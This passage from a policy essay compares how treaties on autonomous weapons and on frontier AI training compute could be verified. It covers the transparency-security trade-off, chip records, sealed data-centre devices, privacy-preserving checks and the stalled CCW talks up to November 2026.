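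Unlike a threshold, a limit on research compute applies regardless of the size of any one run. It would therefore cover the many small experiments that lead to better algorithms, which a cap of 10²⁴ operations per run leaves mostly unrestricted. But the limit would only slow progress, not cap it, so a patient developer would eventually reach the same capability.

### Agreements that only give warning

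Daley considers a weaker agreement, under which the United States and China would have to declare in advance any training run above a certain size and let the other side monitor it, but could still go ahead with the run. Neither side would have to give up any capability, but each would be less likely to be surprised.

This could appeal to two rivals who both expect to keep developing AI and doubt that a small lead would last. A country that expected its lead to become permanent and decisive would have little reason to join, because the warning would help its rival catch up. Daley assumes that a bargain is possible and does not try to show it.

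Such an agreement still relies on compute, which Daley does not consider a permanent measure. Models that reason for longer before they answer can gain new abilities without a new training run. But a threshold set too low does less harm under this agreement than under a ban, because developers would have to declare some harmless runs rather than abandon them. States could therefore set the threshold well below the level they fear, which would leave more margin for algorithms that achieve the same abilities with less compute.

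The warning also has to arrive during training. Daley wants reports from the chips during a run, a fast procedure for challenging suspicious activity, and consequences that increase in steps, from extra inspections to loss of market access. A record that arrives months later, as in the weapons proposals, would be of little use here.

### Inherited, reversed or split?

Researchers on autonomous weapons and frontier AI both found that they could not verify capability directly, but the AI researchers did not simply inherit a preference for regulating use. Gubrud and Altmann looked for evidence later, in the attack, while Scher and colleagues looked for it earlier, in the training run. The MIRI draft lets people keep using existing models but restricts making new ones, which is almost the reverse of the arrangement for drones.

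The physical differences between the two technologies explain much of this. Inspectors can observe a large training run before any harm occurs, but they have very little to observe when a drone has a hidden autonomous mode. These facts alone could have led to the MIRI draft's position, without any influence from the weapons debate. The draft cites nuclear and naval treaties as precedents for its training limits. It also cites the CCW's ban on blinding lasers, but as an example of states stopping a dangerous technology before it spreads.

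The frontier AI literature as a whole is split on whether to regulate use or capability. Harack and colleagues, who know the work on autonomous weapons well, would allow different rules at each stage and use checks at later stages to test whether a developer obeyed the earlier rules. For example, if a treaty banned certain training data, inspectors could test the finished model for abilities it could only have learned from that data.

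The choice between regulating use and regulating capability depends more on whether other states could still respond after the first violation than on whether the technology is a weapon or a general-purpose model. A drone swarm that could destroy a rival's nuclear forces in an afternoon would therefore need limits on its development. Rules on use might be enough for a model whose worst likely misuse is fraud.

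## Transparency against security, in weapons and in data centres

A state that obeys a treaty may still refuse to let inspectors confirm that it does. Inspectors who search a base for forbidden weapons also learn how to attack the base, and a rival could later use that knowledge. Arms control scholars call this the transparency-security trade-off. It largely explains why researchers are more hopeful about verifying rules on data centres than on weapons.

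### How much monitoring an agreement can bear

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, ask why rivals seldom limit their arms. States spent about $2.7 trillion on their armed forces in 2016, and two rivals could in theory negotiate the outcome they expect from an arms race and save the money. The usual explanation is that each fears the other will cheat. A state could remove that fear by letting inspectors go anywhere at any time, but Coe and Vaynman argue that states rarely do this because it would also show a rival where they are weak.

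In their model, one state might arm in secret while the other watches. An agreement has to meet two requirements:

- Transparency: the watcher sees enough that secret arming does not pay.
- Security: the watcher does not see so much that it would do better to break the agreement and use what it has learned, by attacking or by building up its own forces.

If meeting the transparency requirement takes more monitoring than the security requirement allows, no agreement is possible. Sometimes states learn enough from their own intelligence services that they need no inspections. The naval treaties between the world wars worked this way, because spies could count battleships.

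The transparency requirement depends on how quickly a state can arm. Leaving out the discount that the model applies to future gains, an agreement without inspections can deter secret arming if

[*λ* + *τ*(1 − *λ*)] × *S* ≥ *λ* × *G* − *k*

where *λ* is the chance that a secret effort succeeds within one round, *τ* the chance that the watcher detects an effort that has not yet succeeded, *S* what the two sides together save by having the agreement, *G* what the cheater gains from success compared with being punished, and *k* the cost of trying. Suppose *S* is 10, *G* is 50 and *k* is 0.5. If *λ* is 10 per cent, the watcher needs at least a 39 per cent chance of detection. If *λ* is 20 per cent, it needs 94 per cent.

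Coe and Vaynman assume that arming takes many rounds. The software update problem arises here too, because a drone fleet that needs only new software may not fit this assumption. If *λ* were 1, the state would finish arming before anyone could respond, so *τ* would drop out of the formula.

The security requirement depends on what other secrets an inspector would come across. A ban on producing the material for nuclear bombs needs inspections at a few large plants, but a ban on turning existing material into bombs might need them at many military bases, since that work is small-scale, quick and easy to pass off as tests of ordinary explosives.

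Iraq is the clearest of Coe and Vaynman's historical cases. It had suspended its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes by 1996, but still obstructed the most intrusive inspections because Saddam Hussein's government believed the United States would use them to help overthrow it. The obstruction kept other states from learning that the programmes had ended, and so contributed to the 2003 war.

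The arms races that Coe and Vaynman studied account for almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over two centuries. That makes the trade-off between transparency and security important, but it does not mean that the trade-off caused all of this spending, since other obstacles also hindered agreement.

### Two properties of a technology

*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) explains why the trade-off is worse for some technologies than for others. States need more monitoring when a technology has low distinguishability, meaning that outsiders cannot easily tell military from civilian use. Each inspection exposes more secrets unrelated to the agreement when the technology is highly integrated, meaning that it is widely used in both the armed forces and the civilian economy.

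Vaynman and Volpe examined 24 technologies that states have used as weapons or to carry weapons. They call the combination of low distinguishability and high integration a "dead zone", which includes cyber weapons, drones since 2006, motor vehicles, biotechnology since 1953 and space technology since 1970. The only agreement reached in this zone was the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no verification system.

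Civilian and military uses of nuclear technology are also hard to tell apart, because the same plant can make fuel or bomb material. But the technology has few uses and is usually kept separate from everything else, so states have accepted intensive inspections. In 1967, West German officials feared that Soviet inspectors would steal the nuclear industry's secrets, but they did not mention any wider danger to the country's security.

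A technology can move out of the difficult group. In the 1960s the United States wanted inspections as part of a freeze on long-range missiles, because Soviet missiles and space rockets used the same boosters and launch sites. The Soviet Union refused. By the early 1970s it was putting its missiles in underground silos and launching larger space rockets from well-known sites above ground. Once the United States could tell the missiles from the space rockets at a distance, it stopped asking for inspections, and the two countries agreed limits.

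Armed drones, biology laboratories and AI data centres compare roughly as follows:

| | Telling permitted from forbidden activity | Other secrets an inspection might expose |
|---|---|---|
| Armed drones | Very hard, because only software may differ | Weaknesses of other drones with the same parts, and tactics |
| Biology laboratories | Hard, because a fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological agents | Commercial processes and defences against disease |
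| AI data centres | Hard from outside, easier with trustworthy records of the chips' work | Models, customers' data and any military work at the same site |

Vaynman and Volpe's first property concerns whether an outsider can tell a military drone from a civilian one. The problem is worse for a ban on autonomous weapons, because inspectors must tell autonomous military drones from other military drones.

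Vaynman and Volpe also put AI in the dead zone and expect efforts to limit it to fail. They suggest that states manage behaviour instead, which is roughly the position the weapons debate had already reached. But they are extrapolating from 24 cases that exclude components such as microprocessors. They also expect inspectors to need access to the inner workings of AI systems, whereas most frontier AI proposals start by counting and monitoring chips. Daley thinks large computing clusters sit "uneasily between" missile silos and biotechnology, because they are big industrial installations whose work may be commercial, scientific or military.

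Scher and Thiergart recommend building AI data centres away from sensitive military sites and from data centres that do other work, so that close monitoring exposes less about other activities. A government could do this before deciding whether it wants a treaty. The Soviet Union similarly separated its missiles from its space rockets without intending to help American analysts.

### The verdict on data centres and weapons

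Harack and colleagues reach a more hopeful conclusion than Vaynman and Volpe, but only about data centres. They judge that rules on data-centre computing cannot be verified today but could be after five years of serious effort. Over the same five years, the verifiability of rules on AI-enabled weapons would improve only from "very limited" to "limited". A crash programme might cover a few important data centres in about a year, and a more robust system covering more chips would take one to three years of intense work.

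To keep the verdict from depending on luck, they make four pessimistic assumptions:

- Developers can spread the training of a large model over many data centres with little loss of efficiency, so the rules have to cover small sites too.
- Algorithms may improve fast, so the same amount of computing could soon produce much more capable models.
- Armed forces and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work.
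- A treaty may have to regulate even that secret work in detail.

The verdict is also optimistic because it relies on a neutral data centre to which both sides would entrust their most sensitive data. Harack and colleagues write that it is "not yet fully clear" that anyone can build one. They also think the methods available soonest would suit civilian AI better than military AI. The "yes" for data centres is therefore a forecast that depends on a large engineering project, for which they name no sponsor.

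Such a project could help data centres more than weapons because everything an inspector wants to know about a computation is already data. A trusted computer can examine the data and release only a verdict. With a weapon, someone usually has to examine the object itself, which is secret.

### Four ways to verify a weapon

One approach is to limit what a weapon's AI controls and inspect the design to confirm that the AI cannot activate the firing mechanism. Harack and colleagues think this is technically possible, but an enemy could use almost any detail of the design to work out how to defeat the weapon. The approach would also leave a loophole, because a remote computer could still send the command to fire.

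Inspectors once solved a similar problem without opening the weapon. As *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* recounts, the Soviet SS-20 and SS-25 missiles looked identical from outside, but the INF Treaty banned only the SS-20. Their warheads gave off different patterns of neutrons, so inspectors could tell them apart with a detector. The wiring between a processor and a trigger gives off no such signal. Harack and colleagues think a weapon's electronics could in theory be inspected just as discreetly, but they consider this still speculative.

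A state could instead limit a drone's hardware and show that it has too little computing power, memory, internal bandwidth or electricity to operate autonomously. This would also expose the drone's design. It also requires a threshold that separates permitted drones from those capable of autonomy. For small drones that threshold may not exist, because permitted drones may carry processors fast enough for autonomy. Better algorithms would reduce the computing power that autonomy requires, so a drone that passed inspection one year could be capable of autonomy the next with the same hardware.

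Proving which model is installed would deal with the software directly. In the least speculative version that Harack and colleagues describe, engineers from both sides load an approved model onto the weapon in a shared facility. The weapon encrypts the model with a key that its chip generates, perhaps from tiny manufacturing irregularities. The key disappears if someone damages the device. The inspectors record a fingerprint of the encrypted model and can later check the weapon, or perhaps its wreckage, for the same fingerprint without being able to read the model.

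Nobody is known to have built the hardware for this, and every software update would require another visit to the facility. The method would show only that the approved model was still there. Someone would first have to establish that the model complied with the treaty, and tests cannot prove that a model lacks an ability.

The remaining approach is to prove how the weapon was used. A chip could enforce simple rules by itself, as civilian satellite-navigation receivers do when they shut down above certain speeds and altitudes so that nobody can guide a missile with them. On a weapon, the checks would use computing power, the owner could study them and find ways round them, and armed forces might not tolerate a weapon that stops working in battle.

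Or the state could keep sealed logs, as Gubrud and Altmann proposed. Harack and colleagues call proof of use the most challenging of the four approaches, but say that logging needs no speculative technology. Judging the logs is the difficult part. People who read them would learn about the state's operations, staff and equipment. A computer could check them confidentially, but someone would first have to turn the law of war into a program, including the judgement that a particular person was a combatant. A narrower rule, such as "a person pressed the control before the missile left", would be far easier to check this way. That is an argument for writing the treaty around narrow rules, even though they leave out much of what people mean by human control.

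### Cases on the border

The contrast between weapons and data centres is less clear when an armed force owns the data centre. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests fitting sealed supervisory devices, known as flexHEGs, in military data centres that have no connection to the outside world. Only short statements of compliance would leave the building. These statements would reveal nothing about data centres without the devices, including secret ones.

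Finding hidden data centres is a separate task. Baker and colleagues suggest using infrared images, information from the companies that supply data-centre equipment, and checks of building plans for hidden rooms, a practice they take from nuclear inspections. They expect sites that are underwater or otherwise well concealed to be difficult to find with these methods.

Armed forces may also want to hide the location of a declared data centre, so that nobody can bomb it. Harack and colleagues propose putting the chips in an ordinary shipping container. Both sides would inspect the container in a shared facility, seal it and fit it with sensors. The owner could then move it anywhere, as long as the container kept sending evidence that nobody had opened it or used the chips for forbidden work.

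The sensor evidence might reveal the container's location. A rival could set off a small artificial earthquake and see when the container's sensors detected it. Seismic waves travel through rock at about six kilometres per second, so a time accurate to a tenth of a second would give the distance to within about 600 metres, and three shocks from different places would fix the position. If the sensors reported times only to the nearest minute, the error would grow to hundreds of kilometres. But coarse sensors are also worse at detecting a break-in, so the container meant to resolve the trade-off between transparency and security is still subject to it.

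Harack and colleagues suggest a compromise: states may use the containers only to run finished models, and must do all major training in large data centres at known sites. A state that left the agreement would put its training centres at risk of attack, but could expect to keep at least some of its hidden computers for use in a war. They describe the whole idea as highly speculative.

The AI commanding a drone fleet could run in a data centre instead of over the battlefield, but that would not by itself make it easier for inspectors to find, because the computation is small compared with frontier training. In the earlier example, recognising vehicles for one drone takes about 5 × 10¹⁰ operations per second. A single data-centre chip, at 40 per cent of its peak speed, could do this for about 8,000 drones, and the state could put that chip in a truck. The fleet's real constraint is its radio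 link, which an enemy can jam, though some drones avoid this by trailing an optical fibre.

A capable model small enough to run on the weapon avoids even that constraint. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations for each weight and each token of data, so a model with a billion weights, trained on a trillion tokens, needs about 6 × 10²¹ operations. This is below the level at which the MIRI draft treaty requires approval, and sixteen data-centre chips could do it in about eleven days at the speed and efficiency of the earlier training example. Inspectors would probably miss the training and could not read the model in the weapon. If such a model were good enough to choose targets, the treaty would have to rely on evidence of how the state used the weapon.

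Inspectors have a better chance of detecting training that is spread over many sites. A developer might divide a run of 10²⁵ operations into 1,000 jobs of 10²² operations each. Harack and colleagues think that random tests of small jobs would be enough to catch a large run split in this way. If the state runs 100,000 jobs of that size in a year, 1 per cent of them belong to the forbidden run, and 300 random checks have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one, as in the earlier calculation. Inspectors must also be able to recognise that a job is part of a larger run, for instance because it starts from a half-trained model.

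Suppose instead that the developer spreads the fragments evenly over ten countries, each with 100,000 jobs, and only one country admits inspectors. The same 300 checks there would have a 26 per cent chance of success. Daley therefore distinguishes a hidden cluster, which somebody has to detect, from a divided run, whose parts somebody has to add up and attribute. An agreement between the United States and China would need the help of other countries that host chips. Inspectors might also see more secrets with every additional site.

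### When one remedy worsens another problem

Daley argues that the problems of AI verification feed one another, so that progress on one can make another worse. The cycle runs like this:

1. A state fears what its rival will infer from monitoring data, so it releases less.
2. With less data, the rival is less certain that the state complies.
3. Officials and politicians who dislike the agreement point to this uncertainty and demand a higher standard of proof.
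4. Meeting the higher standard takes more intrusive monitoring, which increases the original fear.

Better technology does not necessarily resolve the conflict between transparency and security, because the AI tools that help a verifier find a forbidden training run can also extract secrets from harmless-looking reports. A series of compliance statements might show how often a laboratory runs experiments, and patterns of chip failures might show how reliable a country's computers are. A rival could combine these with satellite images, job advertisements and records of electricity use. It could also store the data and analyse them years later with better AI, so a state has to consider what future systems might extract before it releases them.

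Technical evidence also cannot settle how much proof is enough. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to check a ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Inspectors were needed because instruments could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake. Daley describes both numbers as political judgements about how much uncertainty to accept. The treaty signed later that year did not ban underground tests.

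Power meters show how the first steps of the cycle might work in a data centre. A state might readily accept a meter because it reveals very little about the models inside. But *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) finds that the energy used by hidden work depends on choices the operator controls, such as the number format and where the data are stored, which the meter cannot detect. A verifier can reduce the uncertainty by re-running the declared work on its own hardware and measuring the energy, but it needs access to the work to do this. Some uncertainty remains even then, because hardware varies. Three further chips of the same model agreed with the original to within 2 to 3 per cent, but according to the paper, differences between chip generations and cooling systems are likely to be larger.

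Daley supports the argument with nuclear history and reasoning about incentives. No AI verification regime exists in which anyone could observe the whole cycle, so its strength is unknown. The cycle also depends on checks revealing more than whether a claim is true, which engineers are trying to prevent.

### Checks that reveal only the answer

A zero-knowledge proof convinces a verifier that a statement is true without revealing anything else. A trusted facility that releases only "pass" or "fail" aims to do much the same by physical means. If a compliant state always passes, the answer gives a rival almost no information beyond the fact of compliance. The number and timing of answers could still reveal how busy the state's laboratories are, but the state could avoid this by sending one answer on the first of every month, however many models it had trained.

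Cryptographic proofs of this kind are still too slow to cover all the work of a large data centre. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) proposes a faster method. The operator commits to a record of the model's internal calculations, then shows the verifier a few entries along random paths from the answer back to the question. Showing these entries gives up some secrecy for speed. The method also assumes that models that behave differently leave different records, so a slightly altered model might be harder to detect.

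Scher and Thiergart also mention letting an AI system inspect the secret material and report only its conclusion. Both states would have to trust the AI, which they say would require favourable progress in AI capabilities and safety. The states might also want to check the AI's work. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) considers a similar case, in which an AI reads a worker's medical records and an employer must be able to trust the conclusion without seeing the records. The paper cites a result that limits how much anyone can reduce the work of checking a computation that consults an outside source of data, even when privacy doesn't matter.

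Someone also has to check the test itself. The verifier wants to keep its questions secret, but the prover wants to read them in case the test is a disguised spying tool. For example, a dishonest test could return "fail" whenever a data centre held more than 50,000 chips, and so reveal information about the centre's size. Harack and colleagues suggest that both sides review the code and use openly published tests to check the secret ones. They leave open whether this can work in general.

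These methods answer Daley well where states can express a rule as a calculation, such as a limit on the number of operations in a training run. They help much less with autonomous weapons, where a treaty rule may depend on what an operator understood. They also cannot stop a rival's intelligence services from drawing conclusions from other sources.

Daley accepts that privacy-preserving methods can reduce what monitoring reveals, and wants "filterability" to be a design requirement, meaning that the inspected state should be able to verify what a monitoring system collected, kept and passed on. Recent research has measured and reduced such leakage, but only in six limited tasks, not across a whole regime facing a hostile state. Daley therefore proposes that laboratories, chip makers and government agencies jointly test what each system detects, what it leaks and how quickly it gives warning,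 before governments commit to positions. Scientists took two decades to do this for the nuclear test ban, so the tests for AI would have to run in much shorter cycles.

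## Why states declined, and what frontier AI proposals made of it

Researchers have designed ways to verify a treaty on autonomous weapons, but states have never agreed to negotiate one. They have discussed these weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) since 2014. In November 2026, they adopted a text from which the word "negotiate" had been removed a few hours earlier. Many researchers hope that better verification will make agreements on frontier AI possible, so it matters whether poor verification prevented a treaty on autonomous weapons.

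### Twelve years of talks

The CCW is a general treaty with separate protocols on particular weapons. Its members decide by consensus, so any of the 128 states that have ratified it can block a decision (ABC News, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026). Members banned blinding lasers under this rule in 1995. When they could not agree to ban anti-personnel mines, Canada and other governments wrote a treaty outside the CCW in 1997, and another group of states did the same for cluster munitions in 2008.

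In 2013 a UN human rights investigator, Christof Heyns, called for national moratoriums on lethal robots, and Brazil and France suggested that the CCW take up the subject. According to *Towards Multilateral Policy on Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Blanchard and Goussac, 2025), experts met informally from 2014 to 2016, and the members then set up a formal group of government experts, which adopted the eleven guiding principles in 2019. The group did not settle whether the next step should be a treaty, a political declaration or a clarification of existing law.

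That question held up the talks for years. According to Acheson's *Road to nowhere* (2022), most delegations supported a draft report that contained the basis of a legal response, but the final version had no meaningful commitments. In 2023 the members gave the group a new mandate to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature" (United Nations, 2025). The experts therefore spent three years drafting parts of a document without knowing whether it would be binding. By September 2026 they had reached consensus on the elements, according to a United Nations transcript.

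Some states had meanwhile taken the matter to the UN General Assembly, where a majority can pass a resolution but cannot bind anyone. According to *166 States Vote to Adopt Lethal Autonomous Weapons Resolution at the UNGA*, 152 states voted for a resolution on autonomous weapons in 2023 and 166 in 2024. United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025) gives the next result, from December 2025:

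- In favour: 164 states.
- Against: Belarus, Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States.
- Abstaining: Argentina, China, Iran, Nicaragua, Poland, Saudi Arabia and Turkey.

This resolution only urged CCW members to finish the elements "with a view to future negotiations". In October 2026, 163 states voted for another resolution in the Assembly's disarmament committee, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*.

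The CCW's Review Conference of November 2026 had to decide what to do with the elements. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiations. The United States proposed five years of talks on optional guidelines, according to NPR's *Killer robots* (2026). Halfway through the week, 98 states supported a binding instrument, according to the count in Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*.

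Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, followed the drafting for the newsletter of Lex International, an advocacy group. The main proposal changed like this:

- Early in the week: states would negotiate a binding protocol by 2028.
- Friday afternoon: they would negotiate a "framework protocol", a term nobody seemed to understand.
- Friday night: the result would be "an instrument containing binding and non-binding elements".
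- Saturday, about 2:00: they would "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions".
- Saturday, by 3:30: they would "elaborate" an instrument, and the prohibitions and restrictions had gone.

The conference adopted the last version, with 2028 as the target date. States must develop the instrument by consensus, so the same governments can block it again.

### The reasons opponents gave

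Few governments have openly defended autonomous weapons. *Stopping 'Killer Robots'* (Sauer 2016) reported that no country had argued vigorously for developing them and that only Israel and the United States had suggested they might bring benefits. People who expect benefits point out that a machine has no fear or instinct to protect itself, so it might hold its fire longer than a soldier would and better distinguish civilians from combatants.

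Another argument is that existing law already covers most of the problem. In one draft at the 2026 conference, the instrument would mainly "clarify" or "codify" existing law and add new rules only "where necessary". Løvold blames the United States and Russia for weakening the text in this way.

On the last night, Russia's reason was procedural. Its head of delegation reportedly said Moscow had given no instructions to accept negotiations of any kind. Some governments, mostly Western, also object to moving the subject to another forum. Blanchard and Goussac learned in interviews that states favouring a treaty have kept their General Assembly resolutions modest to avoid losing these governments' support.

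None of these objections is about verification, though they may not be the real reasons. A government that wanted to keep its options open would have little need to mention inspections while more general arguments were working.

### Was verification the obstacle?

In 2021 the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, an advisory body created by Congress, concluded that "arms control of AI-enabled weapon systems is currently technically unverifiable". It also recommended looking for technical means to verify future agreements. Altmann quotes both statements and finds it striking that verifiability was prominent in earlier arms control debates but has not been in the debate about autonomous weapons.

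He adds that in the past, officials sometimes used an alleged lack of verifiability as a pretext to avoid arguing openly against arms control. He is referring to earlier treaties, not the CCW talks, but his charge is a reason to ask whether a government that calls a treaty unverifiable would sign it if it could be verified.

The nuclear test ban is a discouraging precedent. Verifiability was a major point of contention when the US Senate rejected the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1999. The National Academies then studied the technical issues at the government's request and published reports in 2002 and 2012. Those years of technical work were not enough to get the treaty ratified, though this does not show that the senators' concern was a pretext.

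Altmann agrees with the commission that a weapon's abilities can't be confirmed in advance, and proposes checking each attack afterwards instead. The commission's statement fairly describes a ban on the capability, but is much too sweeping for a rule that a person must order each attack. Even for that rule, the word "currently" was accurate, because nobody had built the recorders needed for those checks.

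Verification does not seem to be the main obstacle, since the opponents have recently rejected texts that require none. In December 2025 the United States and Russia voted against a General Assembly resolution on military AI that arranged informal exchanges of views. In February 2026 the United States and China declined to sign a non-binding commitment at a summit on military AI in Spain, according to The Conversation's *Fears of helping the enemy are blocking international agreements on AI* (2026). Fewer than half of the countries represented signed. The text called for human oversight, risk assessments and testing, with no inspections to check compliance.

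States also sign many treaties that nobody verifies. *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* (Wan, Tefera and colleagues, 2026) examined 128 arms control agreements from 1817 to 2021 and found that nearly 40 per cent had no oversight. A government that wanted a rule on autonomous weapons could have proposed one without verification, like the ban on blinding lasers.

There are two reasons not to dismiss verification altogether. It often becomes contentious late, when there is a text whose terms need checking or a parliament has to ratify it, and the CCW talks never got that far. Distrust between states is also partly a verification problem. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, said that governments face a "prisoner's dilemma", because a less conscientious enemy could exploit the limits they accept. Robert Work, then US deputy defence secretary, raised a similar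 worry in 2016, saying that the United States would not delegate lethal authority to machines but might face "a competitor who is more willing to delegate authority to machines than we are".

A government with this fear would benefit from good evidence of what its rival was doing. So a lack of verification probably did not stop the talks, but it could still have caused a treaty to fail later.

### Advantage, definitions and war

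Military advantage explains the votes better. The United States, Russia and Israel voted against the 2025 resolution, China and Turkey abstained, and all five build armed drones. Sauer warned in 2016 that the ban on blinding lasers was a limited precedent because autonomy matters much more to armed forces. The explanation does not fit every vote, since Burundi also voted against and is not a leading developer. Armed forces also have their own reasons to hesitate about autonomous weapons, which might attack their own side faster than anyone could intervene.

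Governments have never agreed on what makes a weapon autonomous, and without a definition they cannot say what a treaty would forbid. The Conversation attributes the impasse partly to a fear that accepting a definition would restrict a country's own forces. If so, the dispute over definitions is largely a result of the military interest rather than a separate reason why states declined.

The events of 2026 also suggest this. The experts' working draft described which weapons it covered, and by September the experts had agreed on a set of elements, but the conference still failed to agree on negotiations. The dispute could return; Løvold describes the experts' report as heavily watered down, and states can agree on vague language while meaning different things by it. The Lieber Institute's *How Lessons Learned from the CCW Can Help Guide the Regulation* (2026) gives an example from an older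 protocol, which restricts weapons "primarily designed" to start fires or cause burns. States have long argued about whether this wording covers other munitions that also burn.

The last explanation is that the weapons are already in use. According to NPR, semi-autonomous drones are killing civilians in Ukraine, Sudan and Gaza, although people remain in control for now. Activists told ABC News that drones able to attack independently have appeared in a few conflicts but are not yet widespread. An army testing such systems in a war, or watching an enemy test them, has a reason to refuse limits.

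The talks were deadlocked by 2019, before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, so the war cannot explain the original refusal, though it may have hardened positions. The United States signed earlier versions of the commitment but declined the February 2026 version, which the change of government in Washington could also explain.

The consensus rule explains how a few governments could block agreement by refusing, but not why they refused. Wan and colleagues recommend avoiding the rule, as states did with cluster munitions. In a process that began in 2007, governments agreed on the goal beforehand, set a two-year deadline, allowed votes and included civil society groups. The resulting convention has 111 signatories. The United States, Russia and China did not sign, and Russia and Ukraine have used cluster munitions in their war.

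A treaty on autonomous weapons could come about in the same way, and might increase the damage to a state's reputation from using them. But the treaty's members would mostly be checking each other, while the states whose weapons worried them most stayed outside. Gubrud and Altmann's recorders would then be of little use, because a state that hasn't joined has no duty to install them.

### A workable design and the will to use it

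Altmann considers the lack of political will the main problem. He hopes that news of a workable verification method will help persuade governments, including those that oppose a ban. There is little sign of this so far. The idea of sealed attack records had been public for 13 years when the 2026 conference met, and the opponents' positions did not depend on that idea.

In Coe and Vaynman's model of arms control, a better detector may not be enough to deter cheating, because it raises the chance of catching a cheater without changing what the cheater would gain by succeeding. In the earlier example, a 39 per cent chance of detection was enough. If success were worth 110 instead of 50, even certain detection of every unfinished effort would not be enough.

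This matters more for frontier AI than for drones, because some governments may believe that the first country to build a superintelligent system will gain a permanent lead. The frontier AI proposals mostly leave this problem to others. Daley, for example, assumes that a bargain is possible. The MIRI draft treaty argues that nobody would gain from building superintelligence first because it could kill everyone, but this argument works only on governments that believe it.

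Still, the proposals could help in a country whose leaders want an agreement but whose officials say that nobody could check compliance. A tested design would either resolve that objection or show that it was a pretext.

### Armed forces that distrust each other

Gubrud and Altmann designed their scheme for armed forces that would not show their records to an outsider. Frontier AI researchers have taken up this lesson more thoroughly than the other three, whether or not they learned it from the weapons work. Shavit, and later Cankaya and colleagues, designed their records for rivals that do not trust each other.

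The designs are weakest for secret military sites, where distrust is greatest. Most of them would begin with commercial data centres, whose owners worry mainly about trade secrets and customers' data. The ideas for secret military sites, such as sealed computers in shipping containers, are much more speculative. Brekelmans's prisoner's dilemma is about these sites. If each side fears that the other will train a forbidden model on a military base, an excellent record of every commercial data centre will not reassure them.

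### Building before negotiating

Altmann wants to test the recorders first in simulations and then on hardware, which would need states' cooperation. He suggests following the example of several nuclear projects, including the United Kingdom–Norway Initiative, in which a country with nuclear weapons and one without them practised checking the dismantlement of a warhead without revealing its design. In a fairly simple exercise for autonomous weapons, one country could fly drones against targets on a test range, with a few autonomous attacks hidden among them, and inspectors from another country could try to find those attacks from the records.

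The frontier AI researchers have made more progress here, with several prototypes and measurements. But companies and researchers ran these tests themselves, and a state trying to cheat would be far more capable than a colleague playing that role. Daley's proposal for joint tests by laboratories, chip makers and government agencies comes closer to what Altmann had in mind.

The history of verified treaties strongly supports starting work on verification early. Wan and colleagues count 17 new agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the 2000s. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, expired in February 2026 without a successor. Wan and colleagues conclude that the most durable systems arose when adversaries had a great deal to lose from undetected cheating and no other way to discover it. If the next period with those conditions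 is short, states will have to use whatever equipment already works.

This advice carries a risk, because a government that does not want a treaty can always ask for more research, and the test ban shows how long that can go on. Researchers could reduce the risk by agreeing with officials in advance on what result would be good enough. For example, a recorder might have to expose 95 per cent of staged violations while revealing no more than an agreed list of facts about the site. A government could still refuse to sign after a successful test, but it would be harder to cite verification as the reason.

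### Acting before forces depend on the system

A weapon that nobody relies on is easier to ban. The Lieber Institute compares the CCW's protocol on blinding lasers, which came before the weapons were in normal use, with its rules on landmines, which armies already stockpiled. Blinding lasers never became normal weapons. The landmine rules fell short of a ban, and in 2025 several European states announced or pursued plans to leave even the separate treaty that did ban anti-personnel mines.

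Autonomous targeting may be even harder to undo than the use of mines. Clearance teams can map a minefield and remove the mines, but a way of choosing targets spreads through software, training and purchasing. In 2024 Altmann thought a preventive ban was still possible because armed forces would not have to give up anything they felt strongly dependent on. He warned that this might remain true for only a few years.

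The MIRI draft follows similar reasoning, since it would not make anyone give up a service they already have. But each year of delay adds stronger models to the ones that states would want to keep. Armed forces are becoming users too. The Conversation reports that the US military used Anthropic's model Claude in Iran, and gives this as an example of AI that gathers and analyses data to help planners decide faster. A treaty that froze models at today's level would let armed forces keep this capability but stop the improvements that commanders now expect.

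This lesson conflicts with the advice to test first. If states agree on nothing during the roughly five years that Harack and colleagues allow for the engineering, the ban will no longer be preventive. States could avoid this by starting with rules that need little new technology, such as declaring large data centres and reporting large training runs, and adding stricter limits as the recorders improve. They would then get used to inspections before the rules became burdensome.

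### Companies, chips and fewer vetoes

Verification is politically easier in some ways for frontier AI than for autonomous weapons. Armed forces own their drones, but companies own most large data centres, so a government can order a company to keep sealed records, or make this a condition of a permit, without asking its own generals to expose anything. It could do this before any treaty exists, and the records would be ready if a rival later agreed to exchange them.

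Companies can also resist, as the American chip industry did over mandatory tracking. AI developers have a lot of money at stake and can warn that a rival country will overtake them, which is the prisoner's dilemma again. But a company cannot veto a law the way a CCW member can veto a protocol.

The small number of chip makers also makes an agreement on frontier training easier to start. It could begin with the few countries that design, make or own large numbers of advanced chips, whereas an agreement on drones would have to cover dozens of producing countries and parts that anyone can buy. That would avoid the CCW's problem of too many vetoes, since the United States and China could start without the consent of more than a hundred other governments. But nothing would work if either of them refused, and both have held back from the efforts on military AI.

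### The diplomacy of autumn 2026

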